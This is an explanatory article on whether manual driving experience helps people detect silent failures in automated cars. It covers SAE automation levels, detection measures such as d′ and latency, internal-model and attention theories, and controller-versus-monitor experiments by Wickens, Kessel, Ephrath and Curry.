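# Does manual driving experience help people detect failures in automated vehicles?

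## Monitoring, controlling and the kinds of failure a driver may face

Many cars can now steer themselves and hold their speed for long stretches while a person in the driver's seat watches and takes over if something goes wrong. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the watching *monitoring* and ordinary steering and braking *manual control*. Most people who monitor a car today first learned to drive manually. Researchers have long asked whether this kind of practice helps people notice failures in aircraft and laboratory tracking tasks, and have more recently asked the same about cars.

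Suppose a car steering itself along a motorway begins to slide out of its lane to the left, with no chime or dashboard light to warn the driver. A driver with ten years of manual experience may notice sooner than one who passed the test last month and has hardly driven since, as most of us would expect. But that depends on what the car requires of the driver, what sort of fault this is, what ten years of driving teach, and what counts as noticing.

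### What the person has to do

The usual levels of driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering society, and run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving anywhere a human could drive). A level describes the feature in use rather than the car, so one car can offer Level 2 on an ordinary road and Level 3 in a motorway jam.

The drifting car is at Level 2. A Level 2 feature supports the driver with both steering and speed, while the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed, according to the summary that accompanies the current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), PAVE's handout on the levels, describes this person as still driving, even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

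At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task under defined conditions. The person may look away but must drive again after the car issues an alert called a takeover request. SAE International (2021) expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after that alert. At Level 4 the system handles its own failures, stopping the car if necessary, and nobody inside has to respond.

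A Level 2 driver has to monitor, while a Level 3 user only has to be receptive. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), an earlier edition, illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which someone can hear without having been monitoring it. Receptivity covers more than alerts. If a tie rod (part of the steering linkage) snaps, the Level 3 user should feel the car pull hard to one side and step in, even if no alert sounds. But the user is not expected to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

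Any advantage from manual experience would matter most at Level 2. It might matter at Level 3 when the driver can feel that something has broken, and it should hardly matter at Level 4.

Level 2 is also the level that many drivers use. In China, the penetration of Level 2 systems in passenger vehicles is 70.5 percent, according to a ministry figure in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). Perez's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that Mercedes-Benz, an early seller of Level 3 in the United States, left it out of the newest S-Class there and is working on a more capable Level 2 system instead. It is less certain whether drivers know what their level requires of them. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch between the clarity the SAE levels provide and what their audience,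 including drivers, understands.

### What can go wrong

A silent failure is one that the automation does not warn the driver about, such as the drift on the motorway. If the car had shown a warning and switched off its automated steering, the driver would have had to respond to the warning but would have had much less to detect.

Failures differ in their cause as well as in whether the car warns the driver. In a malfunction, something breaks, such as a camera that stops working or a brake caliper that sticks and pulls the car to one side. At a system limit, nothing has broken, but the conditions are beyond what the system was designed to handle. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) gives examples of such limits: speeds outside the working range, lanes that the camera cannot track, sharp curves, and animals or pedestrians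 that the sensors miss. SAE International uses the term "system failure" only for malfunctions, and excludes temporary lapses caused by the inherent design limits of a Level 2 feature. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* applies the term more broadly, with codes for weather, road surface and construction as well as for software and hardware faults.

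A system limit and a malfunction can both make the car leave its lane, but they give the driver different clues. A limit often has visible warning signs, such as fading lane markings or cones, so someone who knows roads or the system can anticipate it. If a camera fails on a clear, straight motorway, the car's movement may be the only clue. In a simulator study, Hopkins (2019, *Human Automation Coordination*) compared failures that had external cues with failures that had none. Drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and understood the situation better when the cues were present. Manual driving experience could plausibly help a good deal with failures that have such cues and very little with a failed camera, so a study that tests only one kind of failure cannot show whether experience helps with the other.

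Drivers' reactions to a failure also depend on how serious its consequences are. De Winter and colleagues ran two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants. In the first, the automated car slowed to 11 km/h as it approached a red light, and the automation then switched off 12 to 20 metres before the junction. The car simply rolled on towards the light and could drift slowly from the centre of its lane. Across the two experiments, people often did not react to a failure when the car was moving slowly, though they responded quickly to a crossing pedestrian, a stop sign or a braking car ahead.

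A driver who brakes for a pedestrian has seen the pedestrian but may not have realised that the automation is off. Braking alone doesn't show whether they have, so it would be a mistake to score the quick braking as good failure detection.

Failure detection means recognising that the system no longer behaves normally. Diagnosis means working out why, and recovery means getting the car back under control. A driver can detect that the car is drifting without knowing whether dirt or software caused it, and can then recover badly by wrenching the wheel. This complicates research on experience because experienced drivers have practised steering. If a study records only when the car is back in its lane, better steering will look like better detection.

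### Three questions in one

Even with detection isolated, "does manual experience help?" runs together three questions.

Do people detect failures better while controlling a system than while monitoring it? On the motorway, this means comparing how well a driver with ten years' experience detects failures when steering by hand and when watching the automation steer.

Our two people are both only watching now, but they differ in what they did before, so the question is whether past control improves later monitoring.

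The question of whether past monitoring improves later control is most interesting for drivers who learn on automated cars, supervise them for years, and then have to steer by hand through a fault.

Controlling a car may help people detect faults at the time without helping them monitor an automated car later. If people in control notice a fault sooner only because they feel the steering change under their hands (a proprioceptive cue), they lose that advantage when they let go of the wheel, and even ten years of manual driving would not help them monitor. If control instead teaches them a lasting expectation of how the car responds (an internal model), the benefit might persist when they switch to watching. An experiment that only compares controllers with monitors cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

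### How a transfer experiment works

Psychologists study the two questions about past practice with a transfer-of-training design. Transfer is the effect of practising one task on later performance of another, and it can be positive, negative or absent. In the simplest version of the design, the researcher randomly assigns people who are new to the system to practise either controlling or monitoring it for the same length of time. Everyone then monitors the system and faces the same failures. If the people who practised control take three seconds on average to report a failure and the others take four, with equal accuracy, practising control has shortened the average response time by one second, or 25 percent.

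The equal practice time is important. If the comparison group had had no practice, the people who had practised control might have done better merely because they had spent an hour with the equipment.

The most relevant experimental design comes from Kessel and Wickens's *The Internal Model* (1978). Three groups completed two sessions of three days each, with a joystick and a moving cursor. They had to notice when the cursor's response to control changed.

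| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Control first | Controls the cursor | Monitors an autopilot |
| Monitoring first | Monitors an autopilot | Controls the cursor |
| Monitoring throughout | Monitors an autopilot | Monitors an autopilot |

Researchers can test whether control helps later monitoring by comparing the control-first group in its second session with people who are monitoring for the first time. If the control-first group does better, the reason might only be that three days had made its members comfortable with the screen and the procedure. The group that monitored throughout spent just as many days in the laboratory but never had control, so if it fails to improve, familiarity is a poor explanation for the control-first group's gain.

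To test transfer from monitoring to controlling, Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, compared people who controlled after monitoring with people who controlled with no earlier practice. No group controlled in both sessions, so a gain here would have been harder to interpret. They reported no transfer in this direction, but positive transfer from controlling to monitoring.

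Unlike the cursor evidence, evidence about cars usually comes from comparing novice drivers with experienced ones. This is a weaker design because nobody can randomly assign a person to ten years of driving. Experienced drivers are normally older, so their reactions may be slower. They also know more about hazards, such as where pedestrians step out and which drivers are about to change lanes. That knowledge would help in many staged emergencies even if they were no better at sensing that a car was malfunctioning. The experienced group is also self-selected, since most people who drive a lot chose to, and some who found driving frightening or were bad at it have stopped. And because Level 2 automation is so common, many experienced drivers have also spent long hours monitoring it, so their years of driving no longer measure manual practice alone.

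These differences can bias the comparison in opposite directions. Hazard knowledge makes the experienced group look better and age may make it look worse, so even a finding of no difference could hide a real benefit. Researchers can match the groups on age, but not on everything else. The comparison does include people with years of real driving, which a laboratory cannot reproduce in six days.

### Measuring detection

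The hit rate is the proportion of failures that a person reports, and each such report is a hit. The false-alarm rate is the proportion of occasions without a failure on which the person reports one, and each such report is a false alarm. Detection latency is the time from the start of a failure to the person's report or response.

Any one of these can be misleading. In an invented example, three people each monitor an automated car through 20 silent failures and 80 uneventful stretches of the same length.

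| Person | Hits (of 20) | Hit rate | False alarms (of 80) | False-alarm rate | Mean latency of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 90% | 40 | 50% | 1.5 s |
| B | 16 | 80% | 4 | 5% | 2.5 s |
| C | 8 | 40% | 2 | 2.5% | 1.2 s |

A has the highest hit rate of the three, but also reports a failure in half of the stretches where nothing is wrong, so only 18 of A's 58 reports are correct. C has the shortest mean latency, 1.2 seconds, but misses 12 of the 20 failures. Presumably C reports only the obvious failures, which are quick to spot, and the average leaves out the misses. If we count every miss as six seconds, C's mean latency rises to about 4.1 seconds, the longest of the three.

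Signal detection theory measures how well a person distinguishes failures from normal running separately from how readily they report a failure. The standard index of the first is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into its position on a normal curve. A person who reports at random scores zero. A scores about 1.3, B about 2.5 and C about 1.7, so B is the best at telling failures from normal running, although B has neither the highest hit rate nor the fastest response.

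Kessel and Wickens used a related measure of accuracy, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms as a person becomes more willing to report a failure. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. They combined accuracy and speed in one score, ten times the area minus the latency in seconds, so that a gain of 0.1 in area offsets one second of delay. They conceded that the units were somewhat arbitrary. Such a score can still mislead. With areas calculated from the d′ values above and latency averaged over hits alone, it ranks C first, at about 7.7 against 7.1 for B. Accuracy and latency are therefore worth checking separately before relying on the combined score.

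Most earlier driving studies, as de Winter and colleagues note, examined rare events, perhaps one per session. One failure per driver yields a single hit or miss and at most one latency, and if nobody counts needless interventions, there is no false-alarm rate. When experienced drivers in such a study take over sooner, they may be better at noticing failures, or they may be more inclined to intervene.

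## Theory: why controlling a system might teach a person to notice its failures

When one driver takes over sooner than another, the quicker one may know better how the car should behave, may be getting more information about how it is behaving, or may just need less evidence to decide that it is failing. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, present a model of failure detection that separates these possibilities. They built it for the joystick-and-cursor task, and it applies fairly easily to someone watching a car hold its lane, though it does not account for traffic.

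### How a person detects a failure

The person starts with an expectation of normal behaviour, which includes the usual value of whatever they are watching and how much it usually varies. On a straight motorway, for instance, they expect the car to stay near the middle of its lane and drift a little to either side.

The person then receives information about the current state through one or more channels, such as vision and, for someone who is steering, the feel of their hands and arms. They compare this information with what they expected. A single comparison is unreliable, because a gust can push a working car sideways and a faulty car can happen to be in the right place. Evidence of a difference therefore has to build up over time, and the person reports a failure once it passes a threshold. Someone with a low threshold reports sooner but raises more false alarms.

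Curry and Gai had expressed a similar idea mathematically in 1976. *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* (Micalizzi, 1981) describes their model as having two stages. First, a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the state of a noisy system, makes predictions from the observer's internal model. A decision mechanism then processes the prediction errors. The model's predictions agreed well with data from the laboratory and from automatic aircraft landings.

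This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how a better expectation helps a person detect a fault. Two people are watching a car when a fault shifts it 0.30 m from its normal position. When the car is working properly, the difference between where the first person expects it to be and where they see it has a standard deviation of 0.15 m. The second person's expectation is less steady, so their standard deviation is 0.20 m. Sensitivity (d′) is the shift divided by the standard deviation. Both people set their thresholds to give a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

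| | Steadier expectation (0.15 m) | Less steady expectation (0.20 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, one look | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Failures detected, one look | 64% | 44% |
| Sensitivity, average of four looks | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Failures detected, average of four looks | 99% | 91% |

The 5 percent limit puts the first person's threshold for a single look at about 0.25 m. The second person's is about 0.33 m, which is further than the fault moves the car. Averaging four looks halves the variation, which doubles the sensitivity. It also cuts the first person's lead from 20 percentage points to 8, so a steady expectation helps most when there is little time. These gains require the four looks to be independent, and a driver who glances up four times in one second mostly sees the same thing each time.

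### Why waiting can make detection worse

In the example, both people's idea of normal stays fixed. Wickens and Kessel thought it would change in practice. Someone who keeps watching a failed system gradually builds its new behaviour into their internal model, so the difference they are trying to detect shrinks. Accuracy should then peak at some intermediate delay after the failure.

Suppose that after every look, the first person's idea of the car's normal position moves a quarter of the way towards its new position. The apparent shift falls from 0.30 m on the first look to about 0.13 m on the fourth. By averaging four looks, the person now detects 86 percent of failures instead of 99 percent, and by averaging eight, only 82 percent. So a driver who misses a steady pull to the left in the first few seconds may come to accept it as normal for this car.

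### What a person gains by controlling

In their 1978 paper, Kessel and Wickens listed three advantages that the person in control has: a less variable internal model, the chance to test the system, and more channels of information.

A person who steers should have a less variable internal model because they know what they have just done and can match each response to the input that produced it. Someone watching an autopilot can work out its inputs only if the screen shows the target as well as the cursor, and even then only roughly. A sudden cursor movement may come from the autopilot correcting an error or from an outside disturbance, and the two look much alike. In the invented example, the person watching the autopilot would have the 0.20 m expectation.

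A driver who suspects a steering fault can test for it by turning the wheel slightly and seeing how the car responds. Someone who is only monitoring the automation has to wait until it happens to do something that reveals the fault, because turning the wheel would mean taking some control.

The extra channel is proprioception, the sense of one's own movement and effort. Unless a fault sends a force back through the controls, a person can feel it only through their own corrections. Suppose the steering becomes sluggish. If the driver compensates fully, the car stays in its lane and nothing looks wrong, but the steering feels different. If the driver doesn't compensate, the steering feels the same but the car wanders. In both cases, the car responds differently to the driver's hand movements, which gives anyone who is steering a further clue.

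This argument works only if people notice a change in feel about as readily as a change in what they see, and Wickens and Kessel had doubts about that. They cited psychological research in which people were less sensitive to feel than to vision, particularly when the two conflicted. They conflict for a driver who has compensated well, because the car looks normal while the driver's arms are doing unusual work. An earlier researcher, McDonnell, had noted anecdotally that some operators adapted successfully to a change in the system without detecting it.

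### What a person gains by monitoring

People in control correct errors, which can hide a fault from them. If a driver corrects two-thirds of the 0.30 m shift without thinking, only 0.10 m is left to see. Even with the steadier expectation, this driver's visual sensitivity is only 0.67, and they detect about 16 percent of failures in one look. A monitor with the less steady expectation, watching an autopilot that corrects nothing, sees the whole shift and detects 44 percent. To match the monitor, the driver would need a sensitivity of about 1.3 from the feel of the steering alone, even if they combined sight and feel perfectly.

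The monitor has this advantage only if the automation does not adapt to the fault. A lane-keeping system corrects errors in the car's position, so it may well hide a developing steering fault until it can no longer correct for it. While the fault is hidden, the monitor cannot see an error in position or feel a change in the effort needed to steer.

Monitoring is also less work than controlling. *Detection by Pilots of System Failures during Instrument Landings* (Ephrath and Curry, 1977) found that pilots' workload in simulated low-visibility approaches was lowest when they monitored the autopilot and highest when they actively controlled the aircraft. If looking for failures is a separate task that competes with steering for attention, a person who is only monitoring has more attention to give it.

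Wickens and Kessel thought this advantage might disappear once the person had a second task. But when people do two things at once, the easier task often suffers more because the harder one captures their attention, so a phone call could harm monitoring more than steering. Steering also requires the person to keep taking in much of the information that would reveal a fault. A driver who steers while looking at a phone soon drifts and has to look up, while someone monitoring the automation can look away for much longer before anything forces them to look back at the road.

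With so many factors pulling in different directions, Wickens and Kessel declined to predict which role would win overall.

### Three attempts to say when control helps

In a passage that Micalizzi quotes, Curry and Ephrath (1976) expected monitors to detect failures faster than people in control when steering takes considerable attention, when the person in control adapts slowly, or when the control residual has a low signal-to-noise ratio. The residual is presumably the part of the control signal that normal operation doesn't explain. If it is mostly noise, a person can learn little about the fault from their own steering.

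*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, quotes Sheridan (1976) and Rouse (1981) on when controlling a system helps a person detect its failures. Sheridan preferred manual control when the visible error is not enough to reveal the failure, or when the person's own control inputs help them identify the change and adapt quickly. He preferred monitoring when manual control is noisy, or when it keeps the person's attention on the steering display and leaves little time for other displays with important failure cues. Rouse conjectured that controlling helps if it supplies cues to the failure and leaves the person enough spare capacity to use them, and that otherwise it only adds work.

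All three agree that steering must leave enough attention for detecting failures. Curry and Ephrath and Sheridan all treat quick adaptation as an advantage of controlling the system. But someone who adapts quickly and completely to a failure sees a normal-looking screen, so quick adaptation can help detection only if people notice that they are adapting.

Sheridan's remark about noisy control implies that being in control could help an experienced driver detect faults more than it helps a novice. A novice who steers jerkily adds variation that makes a small fault harder to notice.

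Rouse's version is the easiest to apply to a car because it focuses on the fault. Steering by hand gives a driver a cue that the steering is sluggish, but not that a camera has missed a stopped lorry. Gawron finds Rouse's suggestion plausible as a way to reconcile cursor experiments that favoured control with landing simulations that favoured monitoring. Wickens and Kessel had a narrower explanation for an earlier conflict of this kind. They pointed out that people in the study that favoured control had to change how they steered after the failure, while in the study that favoured monitoring, the aircraft gradually drifted to one side and the pilot could correct it in the usual way. Proprioception would have provided a cue only in the first case.

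These conditions are loose enough to fit almost any result. None of the quoted passages gives a figure for "considerable" attention or for a workload that is "low enough", so a researcher who finds that monitors do better can always conclude afterwards that steering was too demanding. Testing the conditions requires measuring workload and adaptation separately from detection.

### What could last after the driver lets go

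Of the three advantages of control, only a better internal model could still help a driver who has let go of the wheel. Wickens and Kessel assumed in 1977 that it would. Their five participants alternated between controlling and monitoring, so Wickens and Kessel reasoned that any better model formed while controlling would also be available while monitoring, and gave it only a minor part in explaining the difference between the roles. A year later, Kessel and Wickens argued that people form relatively independent models in each role, but that a monitor can still use the one learned by controlling. Both claims can be true if people learn visual cues as well as feel when controlling, but only visual cues when monitoring. The abstract of Kessel and Wickens's 1982 paper fits this, since it attributes different perceptual cues to monitors with manual experience.

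Manual driving teaches a person how a car responds to their own steering, but a Level 2 driver has to judge a car together with its automation. Micalizzi repeats a warning from Veldhuyzen and Stassen that an internal model can have the wrong structure or the wrong parameters for the system it represents. For example, an experienced driver who always moves over slightly when passing a lorry may mistakenly think that something is wrong when the automation stays in the middle of the lane. A novice might not raise this false alarm.

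### Three things manual driving might teach

Drivers learn how a car moves, what other road users are likely to do, and where to look. The table shows how much each kind of knowledge should help someone monitoring an automated vehicle detect three kinds of failure. The entries are predictions from the detection model, not experimental results, and are based on which expectation each failure violates and which channel would reveal it.

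| What the driver has learned | Steering fault | Missed obstacle | Wrong route choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel of the vehicle | Some help, and more if the driver is steering | Little help until braking is overdue | None |
| Traffic hazards | Little help | Much help | Little help unless the route is dangerous |
| Where to look | Some help | Much help | Some help, through road signs |

A steering fault makes the car move in a way people don't expect, so knowledge of the vehicle should matter most. A person monitoring a moving car still feels it sway through the seat, a cue that a laboratory screen does not provide. Looking well ahead and at the lane markings should also reveal a drift early.

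If the automation misses an obstacle, the car moves as it would on an empty road, so the driver feels nothing unusual. The driver has to see the obstacle and know that the car should already be slowing. Someone who has braked for thousands of traffic queues probably has a good idea of when braking should start. Knowledge of hazards can help even before the obstacle appears, because a driver who expects a child to follow a ball into the road is already watching the place where the child would emerge.

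Noticing that an automated car has taken a wrong turn depends mainly on knowing the route. A new driver who grew up in the town should notice sooner than a visitor who has driven for thirty years. General driving experience might help if the car enters a one-way street from the wrong end.

There is a little evidence that practice changes how people watch. *Cyber Ergonomics Sampling Behavior*, a set of TU Delft lecture slides, credits Moray (1986) with the observation that experienced observers are more sensitive to the dynamics and statistics of the signals they watch. But this concerns practice at watching signals, and years of driving may not have the same effect.

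Cursor experiments can test only the first row of the table, and only for something like a steering fault, because the screen shows no traffic and there is hardly anywhere else to look. If practice controlling a cursor helps people monitor it, that supports the idea that the feel of a vehicle carries over to monitoring. It doesn't show whether experienced drivers are better at noticing that the automation has missed a pedestrian.

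### A rival explanation: attention that shrinks

Monitors might also do badly for a reason largely unrelated to what they have learned. Psychologists have usually treated attention as a limited supply. Kahneman's 1973 theory describes a single pool, while Wickens's later work describes several, with seeing and hearing, for example, drawing on different ones. On either theory, an easy task leaves plenty of attention to spare, so a person watching a car steer itself should be well placed to deal with a fault.

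Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose instead that a person's supply of attention shrinks when a task demands little, an idea they call malleable attentional resources theory. As an invented example, a driver has 100 units of attention. Steering takes 60, watching takes 20, and noticing and making sense of a fault takes another 40. With a fixed supply, a driver who is steering has just enough left to handle the fault, and one who is only watching has more than enough. But if the watching driver's supply has shrunk to 40, only 20 units are left when the fault occurs, and the driver may miss it.

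Low workload was an advantage for the monitor in Wickens and Kessel's analysis, but on this account it causes the problem. Giving monitors a modest extra task could help distinguish the two accounts. If the supply of attention is fixed, the task should harm detection or at best have no effect, but if attention shrinks when demand falls, a task that keeps demand up might improve detection.

Young and Stanton wanted a general explanation because they found exceptions to existing ones, such as fatigue, poor vigilance and misplaced trust. Those explanations may still be right in particular cases. A driver who trusts the car and is reading a message will miss a drift whether or not their attention has shrunk. The theory that attention shrinks also needs a measure of capacity that doesn't depend on how well people detect failures, because otherwise it only restates that they detected them poorly.

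In this theory, driving experience matters because it affects workload. In *Taking the load off*, Young and Stanton (2004) discuss their earlier simulator study, in which steering added much more to drivers' workload than speed control did. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, did not reduce the workload of fully licensed drivers in that study, possibly because holding a steady speed had already become automatic for them. Young and Stanton's new experiments suggested that the main reason was the undemanding task, since cruise control can relieve drivers of little work when the car ahead never changes speed.

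If attention shrinks as workload falls, cruise control on a steady motorway should reduce an experienced driver's attention only a little. Automated steering should reduce it more, and a Level 2 system automates both speed and steering. Years of manual driving would not prevent this loss. They could even be a slight disadvantage if novices find watching the road harder work and so keep more attention available.

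Both accounts could be partly right. In *A Proposed Psychological Model of Driving Automation*, Stanton and Young treat feedback, mental workload and mental representations as separate variables, all of which automation may affect. In *Which way now?*, Young and Stanton suggest that the many existing comparisons of active controllers with passive monitors are a good place to explore their theory. But these comparisons cannot separate the effect of attention from the effects of the internal model and the extra cues.

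A transfer experiment is more informative. If two groups monitor the same display under the same load, their attention should shrink by about the same amount. If the group that once controlled the system then detects more failures, something they learned while controlling it is a more likely cause than shrinking attention.

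## Laboratory experiments comparing controllers with monitors

When Wickens and Kessel (1977) looked for experiments that directly compared controllers with monitors, they found two, and the results conflicted.

Lawrence Young published the first of these experiments in 1969. The task involved tracking along a single axis, and participants had to detect sudden changes in the system's gain (how strongly it responds to an input) or order (for instance, whether holding the stick over sets a speed or an acceleration). Monitors took two to five times as long as controllers to notice the changes.

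However, part of the delay for Young's monitors may have come from what they saw rather than from monitoring itself. They watched a display that another participant was controlling. When the system changed, that participant adapted, which presumably reduced the error the monitors were looking for. The display also showed only the size of the error, not the target and the marker separately, so the monitors could hardly tell what the other participant was doing with the stick.

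### The opposite result in a flight simulator

In Ephrath and Curry's 1977 experiment, as Gawron describes it, fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no outside visibility. They flew both axes by hand, only the lateral axis (left and right), only the longitudinal axis (the descent), or neither, and the autopilot flew the rest. Wind was set at one of three levels, and a failure could occur in either axis or not at all. Pilots detected a failure significantly faster when the autopilot was flying the affected axis than when they were flying it themselves, and they missed failures only in axes they were flying by hand.

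The original abstract reports that the pilots' workload, measured by how quickly they responded to an unrelated signal, fell as automation increased. Gawron mistakenly writes that it rose dramatically. Wickens and Kessel also describe controlling as the heavier work. The monitors were therefore less busy than the controllers, so spare attention could explain their advantage, whereas Gawron's version implies that they did better despite being busier.

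The approaches with one manual axis help to check whether total workload explains the difference in detection times. Suppose a pilot is steering left and right while the autopilot handles the descent. Until something fails, the pilot's workload is the same whichever axis is about to fail. If the pilot still notices a descent failure faster than a lateral one, total workload cannot be the reason. Lateral failures generally took longer to detect, but other approaches swapped the roles of the two axes, so the comparison can account for that difference.

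Ephrath and Curry concluded that a pilot's role had a dominant effect on detection, separate from the effect of workload. Detection times did not rise steadily with workload. Wickens and Kessel, citing an earlier conference paper, say Ephrath attributed the difference largely to workload, so the emphasis seems to have changed by the journal article. Young and Curry both advised on Ephrath's MIT doctoral thesis, *Pilot performance in zero-visibility precision approach* (1975), so rivalry between laboratories is unlikely to explain the conflict with Young.

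### Five flight students and a cursor

Wickens and Kessel wanted to know whether workload explained the conflict. They recruited five right-handed male students from basic flight courses and had each one both control and monitor. The journal version appeared in 1979.

The students used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target that moved in two dimensions on a small screen. The target followed a partly predictable path, and a separate, less predictable disturbance pushed the cursor.

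The failure was a change in how the stick controlled the cursor. Control was a mixture of speed control, with a weight of 1 − *a*, and acceleration control, with a weight of *a*. Normally *a* was 0.3, so holding the stick to one side mostly set the cursor's speed, and centring it mostly stopped the cursor. In a failure, *a* jumped to 0.9, so the cursor tended to keep moving even after the stick was centred.

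In the monitoring condition, an autopilot did the tracking. Wickens and Kessel adjusted its time delay for each student until its errors were as large as the student's, so no one had the advantage of watching a much steadier cursor than their own. The autopilot did not adapt to failures, unlike the person Young's monitors had watched.

Each trial lasted 150 seconds and contained four or six failures at random intervals. A failure could begin only when the tracking error was small, because otherwise the cursor might jump and reveal the failure. Students pulled a trigger on the stick when they detected a failure, and the system then returned gradually to normal. If they did not respond within six seconds, the system returned to normal anyway and the failure counted as a miss. Trigger pulls at other times counted as false alarms, and Wickens and Kessel divided the rest of each trial into six-second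 intervals to calculate the false-alarm rate.

After two days of practice, the students spent three days on the experiment proper, with 30 failures in each condition. These are the results when they had no side task:

| Student | Hits, controlling | Hits, monitoring | False alarms, controlling | False alarms, monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.W. | 41% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| E.L. | 77% | 83% | 5% | 12% |
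| R.S. | 47% | 53% | 27% | 28% |
| T.O. | 27% | 53% | 11% | 12% |
| M.A. | 50% | 83% | 8% | 6% |
| Mean | 48% | 69% | 12% | 14% |

All five detected more failures when monitoring, but they were also slower, and the difference in latency was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

### Were the controllers really better?

Wickens and Kessel called manual control superior because detection was considerably faster and "only slightly less accurate". They also argued that an accurate decision can come too late to be useful. All five students were faster when controlling manually, but only three were more accurate as monitors both with and without a side task.

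The controllers missed about half the failures and the monitors missed less than a third, so "slightly" understates the difference. The gap looks smaller in Wickens and Kessel's area measure of accuracy. If we assume normal curves, the rates in the table give average areas of roughly 0.78 for controlling and 0.86 for monitoring. The corresponding averages for d′ are about 1.2 and 1.7, and only E.L. has a higher d′ when controlling. Wickens and Kessel doubted that such assumptions suited their data, so these figures are only a rough check.

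On the combined score that Kessel and Wickens used a year later, controllers do better than monitors, despite missing more failures, if they respond more than about 0.7 seconds faster. They need a larger speed advantage if misses are counted as slow responses. For example, if students took two seconds on average to catch a failure while controlling, and each miss counts as six seconds, their overall average is about 4.1 seconds. Monitors would have a slower average only if they took more than about 3.2 seconds to catch the failures they detected.

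Wickens and Kessel described the difference between controllers and monitors as mainly a shift in bias, with monitors trading speed for accuracy. But controllers raised slightly fewer false alarms than monitors, and they should have raised more if they were faster only because they were more willing to report a failure. Controllers' evidence of a failure seems to have been good for a short time and then poor.

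The distribution of their response times fits this. In manual control, detections accumulated quickly for a little over a second after the failure, then much more slowly. Under the autopilot, they accumulated at a fairly even rate and reached a higher total. So controlling helped people detect failures quickly, while monitoring helped them catch more failures if they had the full six seconds. At 110 km/h a car covers about 30 metres each second, so either advantage could matter more to a driver, depending on how much room there is.

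Later accounts can obscure this trade-off. Micalizzi's 1981 thesis, *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, cites the 1979 version of the study and says that manual control was better in both accuracy and latency, but the hit rates in the 1977 report don't support the claim about accuracy.

### Did the feel of the stick give the failure away?

Wickens and Kessel thought that a proprioceptive cue helped controllers detect failures faster, and recordings of the students' movements gave this some support. After a failure, the stick began to move faster before the average detection, so the cue was available in time. Under the autopilot, the failures that students caught had produced larger visible errors than the ones they missed, but when students were controlling, the visible error was much the same for both, which suggests that they were also relying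 on something else.

But the best single predictor of a quick response in both roles was the visible error, measured 0.6 seconds after the failure for monitors and 1.2 seconds after it for controllers. Stick speed was the second-best predictor for controllers, and its correlation with response time was modest. The three best predictors together explained only about 27 percent of the variation in response time in either role. Faster stick movement also shows only that the student's hand was adapting, which doesn't establish that the student had noticed the failure.

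Kessel and Wickens tested the idea more directly in an experiment that Gawron summarises. People did the tracking task with a joystick that had either 520 grams of resistance or none. Detection was no worse without resistance, even though having less to feel should have made it worse.

This result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which people notice that they are pushing harder. It doesn't rule out proprioception, because people can still sense their hand's position and speed when the stick offers no resistance. They also know what movement they intended, and could compare that with what the cursor did without feeling anything unusual in the hand. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would have to disrupt the sense of movement, or let people see a record of someone else's stick movements without making any. The result suggests that light steering doesn't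 necessarily make faults harder to detect, although a loose joystick is a poor substitute for a steering wheel connected to a car's front wheels.

### What a second task does

In some trials, the students in the 1977 experiment also had a side task, which was to keep an unstable marker centred with their other hand. If Ephrath's pilots had been slow to detect failures in manual control only because they were overloaded, this side task should have reduced or reversed the controllers' advantage.

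The side task made detection slower and less accurate in both roles, by about the same amount on average, and controllers stayed faster. Controllers' average hit rate fell from 48 percent to 40 percent with an easy side task and 35 percent with a harder one, while monitors' fell from 69 percent to 64 and 52 percent. Wickens and Kessel did not consider the further drop with the harder task a clear loss of performance, because responses also became slightly faster and the pattern varied between students. Tracking, however, clearly got worse.

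They suggested that steering and detection draw on partly separate pools of attention. Detecting a failure mainly requires perception and decision-making, while steering also requires choosing and making movements. The side task gave students something else to look at and do, which would affect detection. Making the marker less stable mainly gave their hands more to do, which would affect steering.

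A later experiment by the same two researchers, published in 1980, compared two side tasks, tracking and mental arithmetic. According to Gawron, arithmetic made monitors worse at detection but tracking did not, while controllers did worse with the tracking task. Controllers were again faster overall, and this time they were also more accurate. Micalizzi and Wickens (1980) conclude in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment* that automation may only shift workload from responding to perceiving and thinking, rather than reduce it.

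The two experiments agree less well than this summary implies. A tracking side task harmed monitors' performance in 1977 but apparently not in 1980. One guess, consistent with Wickens and Kessel's own explanation, is that the extra display demanded more visual attention in the first experiment. If the 1980 pattern holds for cars, mental arithmetic would harm a Level 2 driver's monitoring more than adjusting a knob would, as long as the driver can find the knob without looking away from the road.

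Micalizzi and Wickens looked more closely at what monitoring requires. Their participants monitored an autopilot for failures while doing Saul Sternberg's memory task, in which a person memorises a few characters and then decides as quickly as possible whether another character was among them. The experimenters made this task harder in some trials by partly obscuring the character, and in others by requiring a more complicated response.

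This method tests whether two difficulties add up or make each other worse. Suppose obscuring the character adds 50 milliseconds to a person's reaction time when they are doing nothing else. If it adds 90 milliseconds while they are also monitoring, then monitoring and reading the character compete for the same resource. If it still adds 50, they probably don't.

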